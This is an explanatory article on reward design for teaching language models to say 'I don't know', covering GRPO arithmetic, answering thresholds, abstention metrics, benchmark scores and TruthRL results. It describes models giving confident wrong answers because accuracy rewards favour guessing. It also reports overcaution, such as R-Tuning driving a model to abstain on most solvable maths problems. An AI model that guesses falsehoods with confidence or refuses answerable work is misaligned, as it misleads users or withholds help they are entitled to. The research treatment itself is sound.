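# Training language models with rewards for saying "I don't know"

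## Why models guess, and the limits of labelling what they know

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. When a user asks for a fact that the model has not learned, it often gives a specific, false answer in the same confident tone as a true one, which researchers call a hallucination. The model could instead decline to answer, for example by replying "I don't know", which is called an abstention.

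Whether a model abstains depends a good deal on its training. In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each of the model's replies a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes replies with high rewards more likely. Trainers can teach abstention by setting separate rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They can also have the model state how likely its answer is to be right, and score that estimate. But the most common reward gives credit only for correct answers.

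### What a reward for accuracy teaches

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and a correct answer earns 1 point while anything else earns 0, then answering has an expected reward of 0.2 and abstaining has a reward of 0. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 20 points and gives about 80 wrong answers, while a model that always abstains gives no wrong answers but earns no points.

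Guessing gets a higher average reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if it is far below 20%. A model that picks a random day of the year as somebody's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, which is enough to make guessing score higher on average than "I don't know". The two tie only when the chance is exactly zero. Some trainers use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but guessing still scores higher on average if abstentions get the same −1 as wrong answers.

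*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases a general account of hallucination on this arithmetic. It compares models to students taking an exam where a blank earns nothing, so writing an answer is always better than leaving a blank. Suppose Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood, and Model B differs only in guessing whenever it is unsure. B outscores A on any benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that counts only correct answers.

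*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, contains a short proof that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Whatever a test-taker believes about a question, at least one of the finitely many plausible answers must have some probability of being correct. That answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. The arithmetic above allows a tie, but this proof rules one out by assuming that one of the plausible answers is correct.

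Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of these guesses to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Any model that assigns probabilities to texts can also be used to classify them, as valid if their probability is above some cut-off and invalid otherwise. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice that at which this classifier misjudges texts. The classifier rarely goes wrong on spelling, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors. The bound holds for models whose probabilities still match their training text, and later training can break that match. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails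 to reduce guessing enough because developers judge the results by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, below a "fair" reply with factual errors at 5 or 6.

It is harder to say how much of actual models' behaviour this explains. Leaderboards plausibly affect training, but only indirectly, through developers who choose their data, methods and final models by these scores. The incentive is direct when correctness is itself the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Under the usual reward for these models, a lucky guess scores as high as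 a well-founded answer, and an abstention scores as low as a wrong one.

### Labelling first, training afterwards

An older remedy leaves rewards alone and changes the training data. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer each training question once and compared the answer with the reference. They then added "I am sure" to the training text for the questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the rest. Later versions sample many answers and replace the reference answer outright. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, built one as a baseline for their own reward-based method, and it runs as follows:

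1. Sample 256 answers to every training question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Check each answer against the reference.
3. If none of the 256 is correct, mark the question as out of knowledge.
4. Replace the reference answer to every marked question with "I don't know", and leave the other questions as they were.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result, which means training it to reproduce the target text for each question.

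The mark in step 3 is a knowledge label, which is fixed before training and indicates whether the model knows the answer. *TIAR* (2026) calls the same none-correct rule "knowledge boundary probing".

The rule needs a cut-off between known and unknown questions, but there is no natural one. Models answer some questions correctly every time, some never, and many only some of the time. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets the cut-off at the opposite end from Wei and colleagues, sampling ten answers per question and counting the question as known only if all ten are correct. The table below shows how each rule treats three questions, assuming the sampled answers are independent.

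| Rule for "known" | Chance of "known" if the model is right 1% of the time | If right 50% of the time | If right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct (Zhang and colleagues) | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one of 256 correct (Wei and colleagues) | 92% | about 100% | about 100% |
| All ten of ten correct (Cheng and colleagues) | about 0% | 0.1% | 35% |

So a question that the model gets right half the time is almost always labelled known under one rule and almost never under another. The label also depends on the number of samples. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being labelled known under the none-correct rule with 256 samples, but would have only about a 10% chance with ten.

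These labels become training targets. If only one answer in 256 was correct, fine-tuning still pushes the model to answer the question. Under the all-ten rule, the model learns to decline a question it gets right nine times in ten. Cheng and colleagues describe a high cut-off as conservative and a low one as aggressive, and they note that each cut-off yields a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no reference answers to pick out the uncertain questions. It ranks questions by how much ten sampled answers disagree and marks the most uncertain 50% as unsure, however much the model knows.

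Choosing a cut-off means judging how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary "I don't know", but nobody has to state that judgement. With a reward, somebody also has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer, but this makes the judgement explicit and determines how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile.

Questions near the line between known and unknown can be mislabelled. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a lucky guess can make a question look known, and a badly formatted reply can make it look unknown. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, describe a related problem called static conflict, in which two questions that the model represents almost identically fall on opposite sides of the line, so training pulls the model both ways. To avoid such questions, An and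 colleagues train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and keep only the quarter of questions farthest from its boundary. This removes many doubtful labels, but it adds another cut-off and discards the hard cases, where a model most needs to learn when to say "I don't know".

Better sorting doesn't stop knowledge labels from going out of date. The labels describe the model before training, and training changes what it knows. Suppose a model missed a question 256 times out of 256, and fine-tuning on related questions then lets it answer correctly most of the time. The stored target is still "I don't know", so every pass over the data trains the model to refuse a question it can now answer. A model can also lose an answer that is still labelled as known. Zhu and colleagues call this mismatch dynamic conflict and blame it, along with static conflict, for models refusing too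 much. *KARL* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed estimates of what a model knows.

Zhu and colleagues try to anticipate the drift in what the model knows. They briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers well, see which other questions it gets better at, and avoid labelling those "I don't know". This anticipates one round of change, after which the labels are fixed again. A trainer could relabel all the questions at intervals, but with 10,000 questions and 256 samples each, every round would require 2.56 million answers.

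### Learning from the model's current answers

On-policy training avoids relying on a stored label of what the model knows by sampling new replies from the model after each update, so the evidence about what it can answer stays current. Most work on abstention rewards uses an on-policy algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics.

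GRPO takes a question, samples a group of replies to it and gives each reply a reward. It then compares the replies with one another. The advantage of a reply is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token of that reply more likely after the update, and a negative one makes every token less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. The division, known as group normalization, gives the advantages the same spread in every group where the rewards differ. To keep training steady, the method limits the size of each update, and the original version also penalizes the model for drifting too far from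 a reference copy.

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. A reply therefore gets credit only if it scores above that average, which matters a great deal for abstention.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to one question, and the reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else. If two replies are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct reply then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other six has about −0.6, so training discourages the two abstentions as strongly as the four wrong answers. On a harder question where no reply is correct, all eight rewards are 0 and every advantage is zero. The model learns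 nothing from the group, although this is the question on which it should learn to abstain. This reward never favours an abstention over a wrong answer. A three-outcome reward, with separate values for correct, wrong and abstaining, distinguishes between them.

Sampling during training does not reveal what a model "really" knows, either. *REIN* (2026) counts a question as within reach if at least one reply in the group is correct, and says that this boundary depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings. The arithmetic in the table above applies here too. On-policy training does keep the evidence up to date, because the replies are sampled from the current model.

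### Measuring a model that can decline

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a model that can abstain. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 40.

- Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer: 15 of 100, or 15%.
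- Accuracy when answering is correct answers divided by all answers given: 45 of 60, or 75%.

None of these measures means much alone. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, and one that answers only a single easy question correctly has an accuracy when answering of 100%. Papers also define "accuracy" differently. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions answered (75% here), while Wei and colleagues divide it by the total number of questions (45%). Wei and colleagues also report a truthfulness score, which by default is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones (45 − 15 = 30 points here).

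Other measures apply when the model states its confidence, the probability that its answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and 40 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, six of them right, and ten at 30%, four of them right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.2.

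AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

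A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to withhold. Neither number measures how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that hallucinates on every question but has zero calibration error, because it states 0% confidence in each wrong answer.

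## How the payoffs set the confidence at which answering pays

Under a three-outcome reward, a model that abstains gets a certain payoff, R_abstain. A model that answers gets R_correct if it is right and R_wrong if it is not. Let p be the probability that its best answer is right. The expected reward for answering is

p × R_correct + (1 − p) × R_wrong

and answering is worthwhile when this is larger than R_abstain. Rearranging gives

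p > (R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_correct − R_wrong)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t. If a correct answer earns 3 points, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 3, then t is 4/6, or about 67%. A model that is 70% likely to be right earns 1.2 points on average by answering, slightly more than the 1 point for abstaining. At 60% it would earn only 0.6.

The threshold lies between 0 and 1 only if the payoff for abstaining lies between the payoffs for a wrong answer and a correct one. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, as under the usual accuracy reward, the threshold is zero or lower. If abstaining earns at least as much as a correct answer, answering never has the higher expected reward.

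*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to Chow (1970), who studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The problem is the same for a language model, with "I don't know" in place of the rejection.

### One ratio carries the whole design

Different payoff tables can set the same threshold. Adding a constant to all three payoffs leaves both differences in the fraction unchanged, and multiplying all three by a positive number scales the top and bottom equally. The payoffs 3, 1 and −3 from the example set a threshold of two-thirds. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 0 and −4, and halving those gives 1, 0 and −2, both of which set the same threshold.

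The confidence threshold for answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, divided by how much better a correct answer is. In the example these amounts are 4 and 2, so the ratio is 2. If a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, the ratio equals the penalty for a wrong answer, λ. The expected reward for answering is then (1 + λ)p − λ, and the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

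| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Expected reward for answering if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −0.1 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −1.1 |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 0% to 50%, while raising it from 10 to 20 moves the threshold by only about four percentage points. The threshold is easier to think about in odds, since answering is worthwhile when the odds of being right are better than λ to 1.

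In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model at each of these six penalties. They suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the threshold would be 99%. They also use λ to account for the time it takes to check an answer, which can range from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof.

A trainer can also keep the payoffs for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and change the payoff for abstaining. *TIAR* describes a method of this kind by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which the user chooses a risk level t and the model receives 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected payoff when the model's confidence is above t. For a threshold of two-thirds, the payoffs for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are 1, 1/3 and −1, which are equivalent to 1, 0 and −2.

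Under GRPO, these equivalent tables also produce the same training updates, because the advantage formula cancels any added constant and any common multiplier. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out group normalization, so doubling all the payoffs doubles the advantages. This doesn't change the threshold, but it gives the reward more weight relative to any penalty for drifting from the reference model.

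Other terms in the reward also have to be adjusted when the payoffs shift. Mohamadi and colleagues deduct 0.5λ for a reply in the wrong format. With abstaining at 0, a badly formatted reply scores worse than "I don't know" as long as λ is above zero. If a trainer lowered all three payoffs by λ, so that abstaining earned −λ, but left the format term unchanged, a badly formatted reply would earn more than abstaining.

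*TIAR* objects to the payoffs 1, 0 and −1, which Wei and colleagues used, arguing that their fixed threshold of 50% treats all questions as equally difficult. The objection seems misplaced, because a harder question has a lower p and is therefore already more likely to fall below the threshold. A better reason to vary the threshold is that mistakes on some questions do more harm than mistakes on others.

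### Starting from the threshold, as in exams

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule to set the penalty for a wrong answer from the confidence threshold they want. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

Exams with negative marking have used this kind of scoring for decades. Until 2016, on five-option questions, the SAT, an American college admissions test, gave 1 point for a correct answer, took away a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. The threshold was therefore 20%, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and did better by guessing. The American Mathematics Competitions reward blanks instead, with 6 points for a correct answer,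 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong one on their five-option papers. On the SAT's scale, that is equivalent to a penalty of one-third of a point for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 25%.

These penalties are mild because they only have to cancel the advantage of picking an option at random. An open question has no list of options, so a random guess is much less likely to be right and an even smaller penalty is enough to discourage it. For example, any λ above 1/364 makes a random guess at a birthday lose on average. Larger penalties are for the harder case in which the model has some evidence for its answer but not enough.

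Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for every question. A model that is told about a penalty but not its size has to guess how cautious to be. When the threshold is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer if the probability of being right, p, is above it and otherwise say "I don't know". To follow this policy, the model needs a good estimate of p and has to act on the threshold in its instructions.

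### Five questions at six penalties

Suppose a model follows the rule exactly and faces five questions, with chances of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of answering them correctly. The table shows the average results as the penalty rises.

| λ | Questions it answers | Coverage | Expected wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
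| 0 | all five | 100% | 2.15 | 43% | 57% | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 | 60% | 0.65 | 13% | 78% | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.8 | 40% | 0.25 | 5% | 88% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.05 | 1% | 95% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.05 | 1% | 95% | 0.45 |
| 20 | none | 0% | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the model stop answering the two hardest questions, which loses half a correct answer on average and prevents one and a half wrong ones. The next step, to λ = 2, gives up 0.6 correct answers to prevent 0.4 wrong ones. The last step, to λ = 20, gives up 19 correct answers for every wrong one it prevents. This is still the right choice because one wrong answer now cancels twenty correct ones, but the margin is small. If the model answered the question it has a 0.95 chance of getting right, it would lose only 0.05 points on average.

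Doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 does not change the model's behaviour, because none of the five questions has a p between 83.3% and 90.9%. The effect of changing λ depends on how many questions lie between the old and new thresholds.

The example assumes that the model can tell which questions it is likely to answer correctly. A model that could not do this would have to answer all five or none. Answering all five earns 2.85 − 2.15λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 1.3. At λ = 2, such a model does best by refusing every question, while a model that can tell the questions apart answers two and earns 1.25. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training can push a model towards refusing everything even when some questions are worth answering.

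### What one threshold leaves unknown

At λ = 1, all that matters about p is whether it is above or below 50%. If the model misjudged its chances on the five questions as 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, in order, it would still answer the first three and decline the last two, so it would earn exactly what a model with perfect estimates would earn. The reward provides no incentive to improve those estimates, even though they are badly calibrated and rank some of the questions wrongly. If a user then asked for only those answers that were at least 90% certain, the model would give its answer to the second question, which is right 80% of the time, and withhold its answer to the first, which is right 95% of the time.

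The incentive to choose correctly between answering and abstaining is weak near the threshold. A wrong choice lowers the expected reward by (1 + λ) times the distance between p and t. With λ = 1, answering a question at p = 0.1 loses 0.8 points on average, but answering one at p = 0.49 loses only 0.02. A difference of 0.02 is hard to detect because each answer scores either 1 or −1, and even the average over 2,500 answers would have a standard error of about 0.02. A higher penalty increases the loss at the same distance from the threshold. At λ = 20, answering a question one percentage point below the threshold loses 0.21 points on average.

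The user also learns little from whether the model answers. If a model trained at λ = 10 follows the rule, an answer means that p is above 91%, but p could be 92% or 99.9%. Che and colleagues propose that the model instead answer every question during training and report a probability with each answer. The trainer scores the reported probability, and the threshold applies only when people use the model.

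The threshold is the lowest p at which the model should answer, while accuracy when answering is an average over all the questions above that threshold. In the five-question example, a threshold of 50% gives an accuracy of 78%. The gap can be much wider if most questions are easy. Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 1 model was right on about 93% of the competition mathematics problems it answered, with the same 50% threshold.

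High accuracy on the questions a model answers doesn't show that it is cautious. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on each of 90 questions and a 55% chance on each of ten others. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it answers all 100 and gets about 95% right. On a set where its chance is 55% on every question, it again answers everything and gets 55% right.

The confusion can lead a trainer to set the penalty too high. Someone who wants at least three-quarters of the model's answers to be right might set t at 75%, which means λ = 3. In the five-question example, the model would then answer two questions. At λ = 1 it would answer three and still get 78% of them right. If the model's estimates of p are correct, a threshold of 75% does guarantee an accuracy of at least 75%, and it is the right choice if each answer has to meet that standard. A lower threshold may be enough for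 a target on the average, but how much lower depends on the questions.

### The same payoffs as a benchmark

Payoffs of this kind can also be used to grade finished models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. The models have no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The final score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

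A separate model grades the answers and can also mark one as partially correct, which earns 0, like an abstention. Answering is therefore worthwhile whenever a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one, even if p is below 50%. For example, if an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partially correct and a 30% chance of being wrong, the model gains 0.1 points on average by answering.

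A model that declined every question would score 0. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, that would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, answered 36% of the questions correctly and scored 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly but about 49% incorrectly, for a score of about −10.

The benchmark's published "hallucination rate" for GPT-5 is 81%, although the model gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Jackson and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of replies that were not fully correct. Those replies made up 61% of the total, and 81% of 61% is about 49%.

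Scores have risen a great deal since then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the newer results are not directly comparable. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Only selected users could use Gemini 4 Carbon when it took the lead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

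Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share on the list, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its published hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. Ignoring partially correct answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered, compared with about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1.

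The order of the two depends on the penalty. Applying other penalties to the same replies gives these scores:

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | −42 |

They would tie at a penalty of about 0.5. The λ = 5 column is somewhat unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might have declined more questions if its instructions had stated a higher penalty.

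Abstaining often is not enough to do well. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the November list, at 4%, but did not make the top three. Its score was no higher than 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Newer models have come out since that list. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for the share of questions answered correctly. It gives Astra a hallucination rate of 59% but no net score. At that rate, Astra would have to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to match Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54.

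## How a model's own sampled answers replace the stored label

The threshold t is useful only when compared with p, the model's chance of being right, but the training algorithm isn't given p. GRPO roughly estimates p as the share of correct answers among the few replies the model just sampled. This estimate affects the update through the group's average reward.

### Two groups of eight replies

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so that λ = 1. The model gives eight replies to a hard question and eight to an easier one.

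| | Hard question | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining |
| Mean reward | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Advantage of a correct reply | 1.51 | 0.71 |
| Advantage of an abstention | 0.30 | −0.71 |
| Advantage of a wrong reply | −0.90 | −2.12 |

An abstention earns 0 on both questions, but the update makes it more likely on the hard one and less likely on the easier one. Attempts at the hard question lose points on average, so 0 is above the group's mean. With a reward for accuracy alone, abstentions among the same eight replies get the same negative advantage as wrong answers.

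The two correct replies to the hard question have five times the advantage of the abstentions. The update therefore pushes the model towards the right answer and, more weakly, towards "I don't know".

For any penalty λ, if a group of G replies contains n_c correct and n_w wrong ones, then

group mean = (n_c − λ × n_w) / G

An abstention has a positive advantage when this mean is negative. This happens when there are fewer than λ times as many correct replies as wrong ones, or equivalently, when the share of correct replies among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). This is the same as the answering threshold, with the sampled share in place of p. *TIAR* derives the case λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%. The number of abstentions in the group affects the size of their advantage but not its sign.

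Raising the penalty above λ = 5 makes the update favour abstaining on the easier question. At λ = 5, the question's five correct replies exactly balance its single wrong one, so abstentions have an advantage of zero.

The sign of the advantage for abstaining also changes as the model learns. A correct reply always has a higher advantage than a wrong one, so on a question the model sometimes gets right, correct replies tend to become more common relative to wrong ones. Once the model gives four correct replies and two wrong ones to the hard question, the mean reward is 0.25 and the update discourages abstaining, without anyone relabelling the question. If the model later stops answering it correctly, the sign changes back.

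Eight replies give a noisy estimate of how often the model is right. Suppose it is right 60% of the time when it answers, and a group contains six attempts and two abstentions. Wrong replies will outnumber correct ones in 18% of such groups, and the update will then favour abstaining even though answering has the higher expected reward. Another 28% of groups will be tied. Over many groups, more updates favour answering than abstaining, although group normalization can distort the average. A stored label based on 256 samples is much more precise, but it describes the model as it was before further training changed it.

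GRPO also can't reinforce an abstention that the model never samples. *KARL* trained a model on accuracy alone until it stopped abstaining, then switched to a reward that gives credit for abstaining on questions where no answer in the group is correct. The model never sampled an "I don't know" for the new reward to reinforce, so its abstention rate stayed at zero.

Wei and colleagues call a group "pro-abstention" if it contains only wrong and abstaining replies, and "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct reply. They say that the reward penalizes abstaining in every anti-abstention group, but abstentions on the hard question above still gain even though two of its replies are correct. The share of abstentions in anti-abstention groups did fall in their training run, but groups with more correct than wrong replies could account for that.

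### TruthRL on four benchmarks

Wei and colleagues tried the payoffs 1, 0 and −1 on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that comes with web pages to consult. The training set had only 656 questions, according to *TIAR*, which reused it. They tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: NaturalQuestions, which has single-fact questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

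Each model ran with and without retrieval, which adds documents found by a search to the prompt. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, graded the answers against reference answers.

The comparison includes several other ways of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the reference answers.
- R-Tuning does the same, with "I don't know" as the target for questions labelled as out of knowledge.
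- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same labels, but the targets are the model's own written-out reasoning, ending in a correct answer or in "I don't know".
- RLKF, or reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, comes from *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It trains a second model to predict whether answering or refusing is better, and uses that model's scores as the reward.
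- The two-valued reward pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama with retrieval. Truthfulness is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Method | Truthfulness | Hallucination rate | Correct answers, share of all questions | Accuracy when answering |
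|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | −16.4 | 54.1% | 37.7% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −17.8 | 58.9% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | −15.8 | 53.5% | 37.7% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | −8.7 | 48.8% | 40.1% | 45% |
| RLKF | 1.6 | 35.4% | 37.0% | 51% |
| Two-valued reward | 4.5 | 47.7% | 52.2% | 52% |
| Three-outcome reward | 25.6 | 18.8% | 44.4% | 70% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and practically no abstentions. The three-outcome reward produced about 8 fewer correct answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, which is a better result if a wrong answer is more than about a quarter as bad as a correct one is good. It also produced more correct answers than the untrained model, so it did more than turn wrong answers into abstentions. Without retrieval, the share of correct answers instead fell slightly, from 32.1% for the untrained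 model to 31.0%.

The three-outcome reward also led for Qwen with retrieval, with a truthfulness of 23.1 against 12.6 for RLKF, the runner-up. Without retrieval, the scores were closer. R-Tuning made Qwen so cautious that it hallucinated slightly less often than with the three-outcome reward (11.3% against 12.9%), but it also answered fewer questions correctly (9.8% against 18.6%). R-Tuning was ahead by about a point on two of the four benchmarks. Across both models, with and without retrieval, the three-outcome reward came first in 14 of 16 comparisons.

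On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, training with the three-outcome reward made the models far more cautious and raised their truthfulness from between −69 and −51 to between −7.7 and −0.6. Every model still scored below 0, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

The gains are smaller for stronger models. On CRAG, truthfulness rose by 32 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Qwen2.5-32B and between 8 and 9 for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger models started with fewer errors to remove.

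### Hard questions, leading questions and mathematics

Wei and colleagues also picked out the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. On these, the model trained with the three-outcome reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or the two-valued reward were wrong nearly every time. These questions are a good test of whether a model still guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but they can't show whether it abstains too often, because it would have answered almost none of them correctly anyway.

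Questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?" give the model plausible answers, which encourages guessing. Training cut the hallucination rate on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because the share of correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Abstentions rose by only about four percentage points. R-Tuning slightly increased the share of wrong answers, to 43.7%.

The two methods differed sharply on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems far from the training questions. Before either kind of training, the Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems. After the three-outcome training, it solved 84.6%, gave fewer wrong answers, and abstained on 2.7%. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%.

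Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from training the model to reproduce somebody else's answer text instead of its own reasoning. The knowledge labels don't seem to be the main cause, because rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same labels and its model still solved 79.5% of problems, while plain supervised fine-tuning used no labels and its model solved only 16.3%.

*KARL* reran the three-outcome reward with 19,200 training questions from NaturalQuestions and also found slightly better results on GSM8K. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Llama's abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its share of correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. So the caution a model learns on factual questions can spread to other tasks and substantially reduce its share of correct answers there.

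On NaturalQuestions itself, the rerun broadly matches the original ranking. On Llama, correct answers minus wrong ones came to 23.4 points for the three-outcome reward, 6.4 for R-Tuning and −11.9 for a version of RLKF. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the three-outcome reward led R-Tuning by less than a point (6.8 against 6.0), and both resulting models declined more than 80% of the questions.

*TIAR* found smaller gaps on AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline the questions they should. Its main score is abstention F1, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. Llama averaged 77.8 with the three-outcome reward and about 75 with R-Tuning across the six datasets with detailed results. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which relies on stored labels, also reached 77.8. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 86.0 with the three-outcome reward and 85.6 with R-Tuning.

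These are single training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. AbstentionBench is also a weak test of self-knowledge. Many of its questions have a false premise, lack necessary details or have no known answer, so the right response is the same for every model, and evidence about what a particular model knows is of little use.

### Adding the labels back

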